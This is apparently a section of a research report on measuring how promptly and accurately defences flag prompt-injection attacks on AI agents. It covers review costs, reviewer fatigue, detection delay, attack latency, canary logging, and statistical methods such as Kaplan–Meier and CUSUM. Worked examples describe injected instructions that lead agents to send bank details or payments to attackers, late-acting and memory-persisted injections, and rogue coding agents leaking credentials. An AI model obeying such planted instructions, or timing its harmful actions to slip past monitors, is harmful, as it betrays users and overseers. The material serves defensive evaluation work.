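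The last column of the table gives the total penalty per input. For the larger Prompt Guard, missed attacks contribute 0.880, reviews 0.459 and false blocks 0.048. Blocking every input would bring the total down to 0.118, because 11.8 percent of inputs are benign. Under these penalties, the best policy for this test is to block everything, with no detector or reviewer.

The comparison changes at a 1 percent attack rate, where blocking everything would cost 0.99 per input. If the error rates stayed the same, the policy with the larger Prompt Guard would cost between 0.57 and 0.91, depending on how many benign inputs went to review. Lan and colleagues call their costs illustrative, and an operator would need to repeat the calculation with its own costs and an assumed attack rate.

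### When the reviewer is a person

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer's error rates stay the same however many cases arrive, but people may pay less attention as the number grows. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests in the company's coding agent and suggests that review can become a habit. The rate alone does not prove this, since most of the requests are probably safe.

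Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the effect with 125 actions of a coding agent, chosen to be difficult. Fixed rules rated the risk of the clear cases, and a language model rated the ambiguous ones. A threshold then determined whether an action ran or went to a person for review. The penalty was 50 for running an action that should have been blocked, 5 for running one that needed approval, and 1 for an unnecessary review. Sending almost everything to review gave the lowest total penalty. As with Lan and colleagues, the choice of cases favoured that result, because Turan labelled two-thirds of the actions as dangerous.

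Turan then assumed a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, down to 20 percent. Under this assumption, reviewing everything was no longer the safest policy:

| Reviews before fatigue sets in | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when everything goes to review |
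|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan says that this pattern follows from the assumed decline and is not a finding about people. The percentages depend on the slope, the floor and the difficult set of actions. A tester could replace the assumption with a measurement by slipping known harmful actions into a reviewer's queue and recording how the share caught changes with the number of earlier requests.

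## Between which two events should detection delay be measured?

A reviewer can stop an action only before it happens, so a flag has to be timely as well as correct. Detection delay is the interval from a stated starting event to the first flag at or after that event. Evaluations use different starting events, so the same flag can look prompt in one evaluation and slow in another.

### The events of an attacked run

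In a hypothetical run, a user asks an agent to check a month's supplier invoices and write a summary. One invoice contains an attacker's instruction to send the company's bank details to an outside address. The defence logs its flags but does not block anything.

| Event | Step | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting | Before the run | Monday | The attacker emails the invoice |
| Reading | 6 | Wednesday, 14:02:00 | A tool returns the invoice's text to the agent |
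| Deviation | 9 | 14:02:15 | The agent searches the company's files for bank details |
| Flag | 10 | 14:02:20 | The agent drafts an email to the outside address, and the defence flags it |
| Harm | 11 | 14:02:25 | The agent sends the email |
| Containment | After the run | 14:04:30 | An operator withdraws the agent's access to email |

At steps 7 and 8 the agent simply opens two more invoices. The deviation is the first action that serves the attacker instead of the user. The flag comes 4 steps after the reading, 1 step after the deviation and 1 step before the harm. Each interval answers a different question:

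| Interval | Length | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Planting to reading | 2 days | How long could someone have removed the invoice before the agent opened it? |
| Reading to deviation | 3 steps | How long does the agent keep to the user's task after reading the injection? |
| Reading to flag | 4 steps | How long does the injection stay in front of the agent without a flag? |
| Deviation to flag | 1 step | How long does the agent serve the attacker without a flag? |
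| Flag to harm | 1 step | How much time is left to prevent the harm? |
| Flag to containment | 130 seconds | How quickly does the operator respond? |

The flag came before the harm, but the operator needed 130 seconds to act and had only 5. A blocking defence would have stopped the email at step 10, but then the testers would not have learned when the harm would have happened.

### Reading for content detectors, deviation for action monitors

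A content detector judges the text that tools return, so all its evidence is available at step 6. If it flags the invoice immediately, its delay is 0 when measured from the reading and −3 when measured from the deviation. Testers who measure from the deviation and ignore earlier flags would discard the best possible result.

An action monitor has nothing to detect at steps 6 to 8, because the agent's actions still serve the user. AlignmentCheck, for example, receives no tool results. A perfect monitor of this kind would flag the file search at step 9, with a delay of 0 from the deviation but 3 from the reading. The delay from the reading depends on the agent, so if another agent followed the instructions in the invoice at step 7, the same monitor would have a delay of only 1.

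To choose between the two kinds of defence, an operator still needs a common starting event. Reading is the better one because it includes the steps that pass before an action monitor has any evidence. A report on an action monitor should therefore give both delays. Some tests allow only one starting event. In StepShield, for example, the rogue behaviour originates in the agent, so the delay starts at the agent's first divergence.

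### Attack latency

Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, measure the interval from reading to deviation and call it attack latency. Their method trains an agent to resist injections by repeatedly searching for attacks that still succeed against it, and the search favours attacks with a long latency. If t_inj is the step at which the injection becomes readable and t_dev the step at which the agent first deviates, attack latency is

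Λ = t_dev − t_inj.

In the invoice run, Λ is 9 − 6 = 3. The formula does not include a flag, so the result would be the same without a separate defence. Yang and colleagues describe latency as how long a "defender" remains unaware of the attack, but their defender is the trained agent itself. Attack latency measures how many steps a content detector has to flag the injection before the agent starts to act on it, but not whether any detector did so in that time.

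Yang and colleagues also divide the latency by the length of the attacked run or of a clean run of the same task, whichever is longer. If the invoice run has 12 steps and the clean run 10, a latency of three steps becomes 3/12 = 0.25. If the longer run had only six steps, the same latency would become 0.5. Normalised latency is convenient for comparing attacks during training, but an operator who wants to know how much time is left needs the plain number of steps.

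They set the normalised value to zero for clean runs and failed attacks, where latency is undefined. An average over all runs would therefore fail to distinguish attacks that failed from attacks that worked quickly. Their search avoids this by averaging only over successful attacks, and a report should do the same.

To test whether late attacks are harder to stop, they rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks so that the agent makes several reasonable tool calls before the harmful one. They kept the attacker's goal, the place of the injection and the target tool. The attacks then succeeded far more often:

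| Defence | Original attacks that succeed | Rewritten attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections | 6.2% | 20.8% |
| PIGuard, a content detector | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| TSGuard, a check on proposed tool calls | 8.3% | 54.2% |

Besides the delay, the new wording could also have caused the rise, because the rewriting turned blunt commands into plausible parts of the user's task. PIGuard classifies a text when it arrives, so the agent's later actions can't affect that classification. For PIGuard at least, the new wording must explain the rise, either because the detector missed more of the texts or because the agent was more likely to follow them. A fairer test of timing would keep the injected text fixed and vary how many legitimate steps the agent has left.

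### Logging each stage with a marker

Testers can record several of these events automatically. Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries* (not the Wang behind AgentWatcher), put a unique marker in every injection, consisting of the word "SECRET" and eight random characters. A logger then searched every tool result and every tool argument for it, at each step, and recorded four stages:

| Stage | Where the marker appears | Event in the invoice run |
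|---|---|---|
| Exposed | In a tool result | Reading, step 6 |
| Persisted | In a call that writes to memory | None |
| Relayed | In what a second agent reads from memory | None |
| Executed | In an argument of an outgoing tool call | Harm, step 11 |

Wang used these records to measure the lag from exposure to execution in runs where the agent obeyed. For GPT-4o-mini, the median was 1 step and the maximum was 2. Most DeepSeek Chat runs took 2 or 3 steps, but some took much longer, up to 12, because the agent finished the user's entire task first. For a monitor that flagged exactly the harmful call, the delay from reading would therefore be 1 step in a typical GPT-4o-mini run and 12 in the slowest DeepSeek run. The long lags come from few cases, since DeepSeek obeyed in only 17 of the 68 runs in the study's main results.

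The marker does not show when the agent deviated. In the invoice run, the file search at step 9 would probably not contain the marker, so the log would skip from step 6 to step 11. The marker also shows only that text was copied, not that the agent obeyed it. An agent that paraphrases the instruction may drop the marker and still pass the instruction on, while a summary that quotes the instruction as a warning would count as "persisted". Testers should also put similar markers in benign documents, because a detector trained on such data could otherwise learn to flag the marker, much as it could recognise AgentDojo's injections by their fixed phrases.

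*Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), a later version of the study, extended the same four stages to 950 runs and six channels, including audio and PDF files with invisible text.

### How testers date the reading and the deviation

Testers who put the injection in a particular tool result know when the agent will read it, provided the agent makes that call. When Yang and colleagues built LatentDojo, a set of 132 late-acting attacks, they checked this by replaying every candidate and discarding those whose injection never became visible.

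Deciding when the agent first deviates takes judgement. Yang and colleagues give a language model the attacked run and a clean run of the same task, and ask it for the first action that only the injected instruction can explain. The model must consider only the agent's actions, not what the agent writes about the injection.

On 80 cases from each of three benchmarks, the judge agreed with human experts 90 to 94 percent of the time on whether the attack had succeeded. Yang and colleagues also report 100 percent "turn consistency", which means only that every step the judge chose passed a check for being possible. This measure doesn't compare the judge's choices with steps that people picked, so the size of the judge's timing errors is unknown. If the judge placed the deviation in the invoice run even one step too early, at step 8 instead of step 9, the delay from deviation would double from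 1 step to 2, while the delay from reading would stay at 4.

Comparing against a single clean run adds another source of error, because an agent can take different routes through the same task by chance. Testers can reduce this error by collecting several clean runs and counting an action as a deviation only if it appears in none of them and serves the injected goal. If people label the deviation instead, two annotators should do so independently, and the report should state how many steps apart their labels typically are.

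The agent's first deviation can also be the harmful action. In one LatentDojo scenario, a banking agent reads a landlord's notice of a rent increase. A false correction in the notice instructs the agent to update the standing order first, as the real notice requires, and then to send 50 euros to the attacker's account. The attack latency is 2 steps, but the first action that serves the attacker is the payment. An action monitor therefore has nothing to flag before the payment in this run, while a content detector could have flagged the notice two steps earlier.

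### A starting event that comes too early

Even a reading step fixed in advance can be wrong. In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a small detector on AgentDrift to classify a finished run and label each of its steps. The detector missed 12 of the 775 attacked runs in the test, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain read all 12. In 9 of them, the tool result labelled as the injection point contained no legible instruction, and any trace of the attack in the text appeared only in a later step.

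Suppose such a run has its label at step 3 but its first readable trace at step 5. A detector that flags the run at step 5 would get a delay of 2 steps, whereas measuring from the first trace would give 0. If the text contains no trace, a content detector has nothing to flag, so counting the run as a miss is also unfair. These 12 runs are hardly easier for the action monitor, because in 11 of them the hijacked actions were routine internal operations such as freezing a card or moving an email.

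The 9 runs are 1.2 percent of the attacked runs in the test. The true share could be higher, because Pinjari and Saint-Germain read only the runs that the detector got wrong, and the other 763 could contain similar faulty labels. Eight of the 12 misses were delayed executions, in which the agent does some ordinary work between reading the injection and acting on it. The faulty labels may therefore be most common in the runs that matter most for measuring delay. Before calculating any delay, testers should confirm that the instruction appears in the labelled tool result.

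DriftNet can correctly name step 3 as the injection point and still flag the run too late, because it reads the whole log after the run is over. To measure its delay, testers would have to give it the first step, then the first two, and so on, and record when it first flags the run. Pinjari and Saint-Germain leave this to future work, but they expect such a version to identify the injection point once the first hijacked action follows it. If so, its delay, measured from when the agent reads the injection, could not be shorter than the attack latency.

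The length of a benchmark's runs also limits the delays that anyone can observe. AgentDrift's runs have between 3 and 11 steps, so none could contain the 12-step lag that Wang recorded for DeepSeek.

### Steps, tool calls, tokens and seconds

A report that gives a delay in steps has to define a step. In this report, a step is one tool call with its result, but other evaluations count model turns, and a model can make several calls in one turn. If the agent in the invoice run had opened the invoices of steps 6, 7 and 8 in one turn, the delay from reading to flag would be 4 tool calls but 2 turns.

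Delay counted in steps or calls doesn't depend on hardware speed, so these units suit comparisons between defences. However, a quick lookup and a long download count the same. In the invoice run, the one step between flag and harm lasted 5 seconds. If sending the email had required a ten-minute upload first, the margin would still have been one step, but the operator could have prevented the harm.

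Seconds are the right unit for judging whether a person can respond in time. The delay in seconds depends on the hardware, the load on the system and the speed of the tools, so a delay measured in a fast test environment may not apply elsewhere. Tokens measure how much text separates the injection from the flag. This is useful for defences with a limited input, because an injection from 20,000 tokens ago may no longer be in the text that the defence receives. Models divide text into tokens differently, so a report that gives the delay in tokens must also name the tokeniser.

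Testers can avoid choosing between steps and clock time by storing a step number and a time stamp for every event. Some data sets don't allow this. For example, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) count turns in *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security* because their setting has no clock times.

### Computing time is not detection delay

Yu and colleagues call their detector "low-latency", which describes the time one check takes and can be mistaken for detection delay. The detector is a set of decision trees that uses 42 features of the session so far, such as how often the agent has recently used risky tools. One check takes a median of 4.6 milliseconds on a single processor thread, compared with about 43 milliseconds on a graphics processor for three detectors that use the language model Qwen3-4B.

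These figures measure how long a single check takes to compute, but not at which step the detector first recognises an attack. Yu and colleagues' percentages imply that they allow about 0.8 seconds for the agent's model to plan each step. Recognising an attack one step later would therefore add a delay about 20 times as long as the time the faster detector saves.

Another of their measures comes closer to the question of timing. It is the share of attack sessions that the detector stops before an unsafe action:

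| Detector | Computing time per check | Attack sessions stopped in time |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 0.4 ms | 68% |
| Decision trees | 4.6 ms | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, current turn only | 43 ms | 15% |
| Qwen3-4B, last three turns | 43 ms | 77% |

The two Qwen3-4B detectors take the same time per check but differ widely in how many attacks they stop. All the sessions are synthetic, and Yu and colleagues designed the attacks to unfold over several turns, which puts a detector that reads only one turn at a disadvantage. The percentages also give little information about the delay, because a detector gets the same credit for flagging an attack at the first turn as for flagging it just before the harm.

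Computing time adds to detection delay if the agent keeps working during the check. AgentWatcher's check takes 8.2 seconds on average. If the agent waits for the verdict, the user waits an extra 8.2 seconds, but the agent takes no further steps. If it carries on at 5 seconds a step, as in the invoice run, it completes one more step and starts another before the verdict arrives.

### When the defence runs its checks

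A step number alone doesn't show whether a flag came in time to prevent harm. At step 11 of the invoice run, the model proposes sending the email, software sends it and a confirmation returns. A defence can prevent the harm only by flagging the proposed call before it is executed, but a flag on the confirmation would also be logged as step 11. Testers should therefore also record whether each check took place before or after execution.

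Wang measured how much the wording of each step differed from the user's task, on a scale where 0 means the same words. In GPT-4o-mini runs with an injection in memory, the first two steps scored 0.571 and 0.747, close to the 0.563 and 0.714 of clean runs. The score reached 0.868 only at the third step, when the agent sent the harmful email. Wang concludes that the measure is useful for investigating an attack afterwards but not for preventing one. A defence that calculated the score from the proposed call could in principle still block the email. But a classifier that relied heavily on this measure did no better than chance on kinds of attack left out of its training, so checking earlier would not by itself make such a defence reliable.

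Yu and colleagues' detector runs before each tool call executes. For more sensitive settings, they suggest also running it when new content reaches the agent, which would let it raise a flag when the agent reads that content.

Some defences run only at intervals, which sets a minimum delay. If a monitor checks the run after steps 5, 10 and 15, it can't flag an injection read at step 6 before step 10. The delay of 4 steps in the invoice run would be the best possible result. With a check every k steps, a perfect detector's delay lies between 0 and k − 1 steps, and averages (k − 1)/2 if injections are equally likely to arrive at any step. For k = 5, the average is 2. Reporting this minimum beside the measured delay lets readers separate the effect of the schedule from that of the detector. A defence that runs only before risky actions also has a minimum delay, which depends on when the agent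 first attempts such an action.

### Injections in several pieces or in memory

An attacker can split an instruction between two documents, so that the agent reads one half at step 6 and the other at step 8. Evaluators can then measure the delay from step 6, when the agent first reads any part of the attack, or from step 8, when it has read the complete instruction. A test report has to state which step it uses, because a content detector may have nothing recognisable to flag until the second half arrives.

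When an agent stores an injected instruction, days can pass between its first reading the instruction and the harm. Suppose that on Monday an agent summarises a web page and saves the summary, including an injected instruction, to its memory. On Thursday, in a new session, it loads the summary and obeys the instruction. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a review of known incidents, describes how such attacks make a single injection persist across sessions.

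If testers treat each session as a separate run, Monday's session looks like a failed attack, since the agent read the instruction and did nothing harmful. Thursday's session contains an injection that no outside source delivered that day. The calendar time since Monday's reading and the number of steps since Thursday's reading are both useful measures of delay. Adding steps across the two sessions would make little sense, because the total would depend on how much unrelated work the agent did in between.

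Wang's "persisted" stage records when an injection enters memory. When one agent summarised a poisoned web page for another, the marker reached memory in all 8 runs with GPT-4o-mini, in 3 of 20 with GPT-5-mini and in none of 40 with two Claude models. In other runs, Wang placed the injection in memory before the session began, so a filter that checks what the agent writes to memory could not catch it. The first chance to flag the injection came when the agent read it from memory.

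Containment also takes longer for a stored injection. Stopping Thursday's run ends that hijack, but the instruction stays in memory, where later sessions can read it until someone deletes the entry.

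## How should missed attacks and premature flags count in the delay?

In the invented test of 500 runs, the defence flags 80 of the 100 attacked runs. Suppose the testers now record when the first flag came in each run, counting steps from the agent's reading of the injection:

| First flag | Attacked runs |
|---|---|
| Before the reading (premature) | 3 |
| At the reading (delay 0) | 45 |
| 2 steps later | 20 |
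| 8 steps later | 12 |
| Never | 20 |

Only 77 runs have a valid delay, with a mean of (45 × 0 + 20 × 2 + 12 × 8)/77 = 1.8 steps and a median of 0. The defence never flags one attack in five, but someone who saw only the mean and median would think it reacts almost at once. If the harm always comes 3 steps after the reading, the defence flags 65 of the 100 attacks in time.

The mean delay can improve when the defence gets worse. If the defence missed the 12 attacks it now flags after 8 steps, the mean over valid detections would fall to 40/65 = 0.6 steps.

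### A curve over all attacks

To avoid this, testers can plot the share of all attacks that have a valid flag by each delay:

| Delay (steps) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3–7 | 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged by then | 45% | 45% | 65% | 65% | 77% |

An operator can find on the curve the delay at which harm would occur and read the share of attacks flagged before then. The curve levels off at 77 percent because the 20 missed attacks and the 3 premature flags stay in the denominator.

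The curves of two defences can cross. A defence that flags no attacks in the first 3 steps and 85 percent of them at the fourth is better than this one if attacks take 6 steps to cause harm, but useless if they take 3. If the time to harm varies between runs, testers should compare the time of each flag with the time of harm in the same run.

A report that needs a single number can use a capped mean, which counts every miss as a fixed maximum delay. With a cap of 10 steps, the mean over the 97 runs without a premature flag is (136 + 20 × 10)/97 = 3.5 steps. If the defence also missed the 12 attacks it detected slowly, the mean would rise to 3.7, so this measure correctly gets worse when the defence misses more attacks. However, the result depends heavily on the cap. With a cap of 20 steps, the original defence would have a mean of 5.5.

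The median delay can be calculated without capping the delay for missed attacks. *On Multi-entity, Multivariate Quickest Change Point Detection* (Kor, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2025) looks for sudden changes in crowd behaviour and assigns an infinite alarm time when no alarm comes. If the 20 misses are given an infinite delay, the median over the 97 runs is 2 steps instead of 0. If a defence misses more than half of the attacks, its median delay is infinite, which is a fair description of its performance.

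### Missed attacks and interrupted runs

A run can end without a flag for two reasons. If the attack succeeded and the run finished, the defence missed it. But if the test's step limit stopped the run 5 steps after the agent read the attack, nobody knows whether a flag would have come at step 8. Statisticians call such an observation censored.

Suppose that 8 of the 20 unflagged runs hit a step limit 5 steps after the reading, and that the attack succeeded in the other 12. The defence flagged 77 of the 97 runs without a premature flag, or 79 percent. Without the step limit, it might have flagged anywhere from none to all of the 8 interrupted runs, so the right figure is between 79 percent and 88 percent (85/97). A report can give this range.

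Survival methods, which medical researchers developed for patients who leave a study early, give an estimate within the range. The Kaplan–Meier method works through the delays at which flags occur and considers only the runs still under observation and not yet flagged:

- At delay 0, the defence flags 45 of 97 runs, so 52/97 remain unflagged.
- At delay 2, it flags 20 of 52, so 32/52 of those remain.
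- By delay 8, the step limit has removed 8 of the 32. The defence flags 12 of the other 24, so half remain.

The estimated share still unflagged is 52/97 × 32/52 × 1/2 = 0.16, so the defence would have flagged about 84 percent by delay 8.

The 12 definite misses have to stay in the calculation to the end. If those runs ended at delay 6 and the testers treated them as interrupted too, only 12 other runs would remain at delay 8. The defence flags all 12, so the estimated share of attacks it eventually catches would be 100%.

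The method also assumes that interrupted runs resemble the others. This may be wrong, because a fixed step limit mostly interrupts runs in which the injection came late, and late injections could be harder to recognise.

### Premature flags as a separate outcome

The three premature flags should be counted separately from both the detections and the misses. Before the agent reads the injection, the run contains no evidence of it, so each flag must be a reaction to something harmless. A defence that blocks runs it flags would have prevented the attack by luck, but would also have stopped a benign run at the same point.

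Every attacked run therefore has one of three outcomes: a premature flag (3 percent), a valid first flag (77 percent) or no flag (20 percent). Statisticians call these competing outcomes, because each run can have only one. Leaving the premature flags out of the denominator gives 77/97 = 79 percent, the share of valid detections among runs that reached the injection without a flag. The difference is small here but can be large. If a defence flagged 60 of 100 attacked runs prematurely, flagged 36 validly and missed 4, its success rate would be 90 percent with premature flags left out, although only 36 percent of attacked runs received a valid first flag.

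The share of runs with a premature flag also depends on where testers place the injection. If each step has an independent 1 percent chance of a false flag, 5 percent of runs get a premature flag when the agent reads the injection at step 6, and 18 percent do when the agent reads it at step 21.

How the defence and its log work determines what testers can learn about these runs:

- If the defence blocks, the run ends at the premature flag. Nobody can tell whether the defence would have recognised the injection.
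- If the log keeps only the first flag, the run continues, but any later flag is lost.
- If the log keeps every flag, a run can have both a premature flag and a valid one.

Suppose the testers find in a full log that the defence also flagged the injection on arrival in two of the three runs with a premature flag. They could then report 79 valid detections, 47 of them at delay 0, and report the 3 runs with a premature flag separately. The same defence had 77 valid detections when only first flags counted.

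A full log gives more information but can make noisy defences look better than they are. A defence that flags every step has a delay of 0 in all 100 runs. One that flags a random tenth of all steps would flag 34 percent of injections at the step where the agent reads them or within the next 3 steps. Delays from a full log should therefore be reported with the rate of false flags per step. Counting only the first flag in each run penalises noise, because a defence that flags every step is then premature in every run where the injection comes after the first step.

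### Early detection in StepShield

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for the timing of flags. GPT-4o and Claude 3 wrote its 9,429 coding-agent runs from 127 patterns of real or documented incidents, such as leaking credentials or deleting data. An agent is "rogue" if it departs from its authorised task in a harmful way, and the delay starts at the first rogue step. The rogue behaviour comes from the agent itself rather than from an injection, but the measurement problems are the same.

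The main comparison uses 108 rogue and 108 clean runs from incident patterns that played no part in developing the detectors. Each detector sees one step at a time, before the agent executes it, and only its first flag counts. Felicia and colleagues define two measures of timing:

- The Early Intervention Rate is the share of detected rogue runs in which the first flag comes at the first rogue step or at most 3 steps after it.
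- The Intervention Gap is the mean number of steps from the first rogue step to the flag, with premature flags counted as negative.

The last column below is recall times the early rate, which gives the share of all rogue runs that the detector flagged early:

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Early rate | Gap (steps) | Early, all rogue runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 0.86 | 77.8% | 0.23 | −5.0 | 0.20 |
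| 23 categories of constraint | 0.24 | 25.0% | 0.08 | −5.3 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 0.95 | 5.6% | 0.89 | −0.4 | 0.85 |
| Patterns, then judge if unsure | 0.76 | 44.4% | 0.40 | −2.7 | 0.30 |

The text patterns' recall is nearly as high as the judge's, but it overstates their performance because more than three-quarters of their flags on rogue runs came before anything had gone wrong.

Felicia and colleagues conclude that the patterns' timing is no better than chance, because a flag at a random step would have an early rate of 0.24. That baseline is hard to reproduce. Their formula picks the random step only from the first rogue step onwards, which would give about 0.73 for the run lengths they describe. Picking it from the whole run would give about 0.37. The patterns' early rate is lower than both figures, so the conclusion still holds. The results table also lists an early rate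 of 0.12 for a detector that flags a random half of the runs. This is 0.24 multiplied by a recall of 0.5, so it can't be compared with the other early rates in that table.

A calculation shows how little the text patterns' flags depend on the rogue behaviour. A detector that flagged each step of a 12-step run with an independent probability of 12 percent would flag 78 percent of clean runs, like the text patterns. If the first rogue step were step 7, the detector's early rate would be 0.24, also like the text patterns.

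### What the two measures hide

The early rate leaves out missed attacks. A detector that flags only one of 108 rogue runs, but flags it in time, has an early rate of 1. In StepShield's comparison of judges, the early rate was 0.97 for OpenAI's o4-mini and 0.89 for GPT-4.1-mini. But o4-mini missed more rogue runs, so both flagged about 85 percent of all rogue runs early. o4-mini still had a lower false positive rate, at 0.9 percent compared with 5.6 percent. In the invented test, the early rate is 65/80 = 0.81, and multiplying it by the recall of 0.80 gives the 65 percent of attacks flagged in time.

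The signed gap has a different fault, because early mistakes cancel late detections. One flag 5 steps too early and another 5 steps too late have an average gap of 0, the same as two perfectly timed flags. If the three premature flags in the invented test came 5 steps before the reading, including these false alarms would make the defence look faster by lowering the mean delay from 1.8 steps to (136 − 15)/80 = 1.5.

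The judge's gap of −0.4 steps is also hard to interpret. The published figures imply that the judge flagged 92 of the 108 rogue runs early, 4 later, 7 prematurely and 5 not at all. These four counts are more informative than the gap and would fit in the same table.

StepShield also reports the share of tokens in the rogue part of a run that a flag would have prevented. The text patterns reach 79 percent, but only because the calculation leaves out their premature flags and the runs they missed.

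The early rate also depends on the choice of a 3-step window. In the previous section's invoice run, the harm came 2 steps after the agent deviated, so a flag 3 steps after the deviation would count as early even though the email had already gone out. On a larger set of 1,278 runs, the judge's early rate was 0.34 with a 1-step window, 0.59 with 3 steps and 0.91 with 10. Readers therefore need the full curve of early rate against window length, or at least the rate for a window that matches the time to harm.

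The larger set also shows how much the results depend on the clean runs. The text patterns flagged 18.6 percent of its clean runs and the judge flagged 36.4 percent, the reverse of their order in the main comparison. Felicia and colleagues explain that these runs came from the same templates as the clean runs used to develop the patterns, which made them easy for the patterns and hard for the judge. The judge still had the better early rate, 0.59 against 0.26. This supports the finding about timing, but one set of 847 patterns is weak evidence for their general claim that such rules are unsuitable for real-time monitoring.

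The judge's early rate also varied with the position of the first rogue step. On the larger set, it was 0.68 when that step fell in the first quarter of the run and 0.49 when it fell in the last quarter. If agent defences behave similarly, survival estimates that treat runs with late injections like other runs will be too optimistic.

### Faster flags cost more false alarms

Any defence can shorten its delay by lowering its threshold, so a delay means little without a false-alarm rate. The theory of quickest change detection describes this trade-off. It deals with how soon an observer can notice that the statistical behaviour of a series of observations has changed, at an unknown moment, without raising too many false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), illustrates the trade-off with a small shift in an average after 500 observations.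 With one threshold, the alarm came 60 observations after the shift, but halving the threshold caused a false alarm at observation 112.

The simplest method raises an alarm as soon as one observation crosses a threshold, as most of the defences discussed so far do. It discards all earlier evidence. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) method instead keeps a running total of the evidence that a change has occurred:

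W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + ℓ_n), starting from W_0 = 0.

Here ℓ_n is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for step n's score, which is the score's likelihood after the change divided by its likelihood before the change. Evidence for a change raises the total, and evidence against it lowers it, but never below zero. The defence flags when the total reaches a threshold.

Suppose that a defence rates each step "high" or "low". Before the agent reads an injection, 10 percent of steps are high, and afterwards 60 percent are. A high step then contributes ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.79 and a low one ln(0.4/0.9) = −0.81, or about +2 and −1. Here is a run in which the agent reads the injection at step 6 and the threshold is 7:

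| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | low | low | high | low | low | high | low | high | high | high |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The defence flags the run at step 10, a delay of 4 steps. A rule that flags any high step would have flagged it prematurely at step 3.

The usual measure of false alarms in this theory is the average run length, the mean number of steps until a false alarm when no attack ever comes. "Run" here means an unbroken stretch of monitoring, which can cover many runs of an agent. For the invented ratings, one can calculate both the average run length and the mean delay after an injection, assuming that earlier steps have left no evidence to build on:

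| Rule | Steps until a false alarm | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| One high step | 10 | 0.7 |
| Two high steps in a row | 110 | 3.4 |
| Three high steps in a row | 1,110 | 8.1 |
| CUSUM, threshold 6 | 763 | 5.8 |
| CUSUM, threshold 7 | 2,311 | 7.3 |

CUSUM with a threshold of 7 is faster than waiting for three high steps in a row and raises half as many false alarms, because a single low step doesn't erase all the earlier evidence. With 20 steps per agent run, CUSUM would flag just under 1 percent of benign runs.

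### How fast could any defence be?

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no method can beat a certain trade-off between delay and false alarms. When false alarms are very rare, the shortest possible mean delay is approximately

ln(average run length)/D,

where D is the information gained per step, the average of ℓ after the change. His measure of delay assumes the least favourable history before the change, and CUSUM reaches the limit as false alarms become rarer. A later measure by Moshe Pollak averages only over cases with no alarm before the change. It corresponds to leaving out the three premature flags, which is safe only because the theory always reports the false-alarm rate as well.

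In the example, D = 0.6 × 1.79 − 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.75, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds about ln(10)/0.75 = 3.1 steps to the delay. If a defence gave high ratings to 1 percent of steps before the injection and 90 percent after it, D would be 3.8, and the same reduction in false alarms would add only 0.6 steps. Improving the rating of individual steps is thus the most effective way to shorten the delay at a fixed false-alarm rate.

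The formula predicts this trade-off better than it predicts the delay itself. At an average run length of 2,311 steps, it gives a delay of 10.3 steps, but the CUSUM in the table needs only 7.3. It correctly predicts the 1.5-step difference between the two CUSUM rows. Testers should not treat the formula as a strict minimum for runs of 10 or 20 steps.

The theory fits agents only in part, because it assumes that the change lasts. After a hijack, the agent's actions may look suspicious for several steps, and an action monitor can collect evidence from each. But a content detector may see the injection in only one tool result, and the ordinary text that follows adds no evidence. In *Amplify, Don't Create*, Corll (2026) tested accumulated injection scores on a few agent runs and found that they helped only where single items already scored above benign ones.

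The basic theory also assumes independent observations, whereas steps in an agent's run depend on each other. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gives a related test for a series of tasks. The test limits false alarms without assuming independence, but it requires that the chance of a harmful event without an attack never exceeds a stated value. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM to agent failures during a run, and *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies it to how unpredictable the tokens of a prompt are.

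### An application to language models

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied the theory to hallucinations, the unsupported statements that language models sometimes produce. The change is the first hallucinated token, and the delay is the number of tokens until the alarm. The test covered 2,700 generated texts, 943 of which contained a hallucination. Itkin set each detector's threshold to give one false alarm per 100 correct tokens:

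| Detector | Recall | Mean delay among detected |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, token by token | 0.31 | 30.8 tokens |
| Decision trees, token by token | 0.40 | 17.9 tokens |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 0.24 | 11.5 tokens |

The fastest detector in this table also has the lowest recall. Itkin therefore calculated a second mean in which every miss or premature alarm counts as the longest delay possible in that text. This mean was between 56 and 66 tokens, about five times the mean of 11.5 tokens for detected hallucinations alone.

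Premature alarms must account for part of the low recall, because the network's recall rose from 0.24 to 0.32 when Itkin raised its threshold so that false alarms came only every 200 tokens. A higher threshold can remove a premature alarm that had kept a later one from counting, but it can't turn a miss into a detection. Reporting misses and premature alarms separately would have shown this.

The false-alarm rate is also less strict than it sounds. The texts average about 120 tokens, so one false alarm per 100 tokens means more than one per clean text on average.

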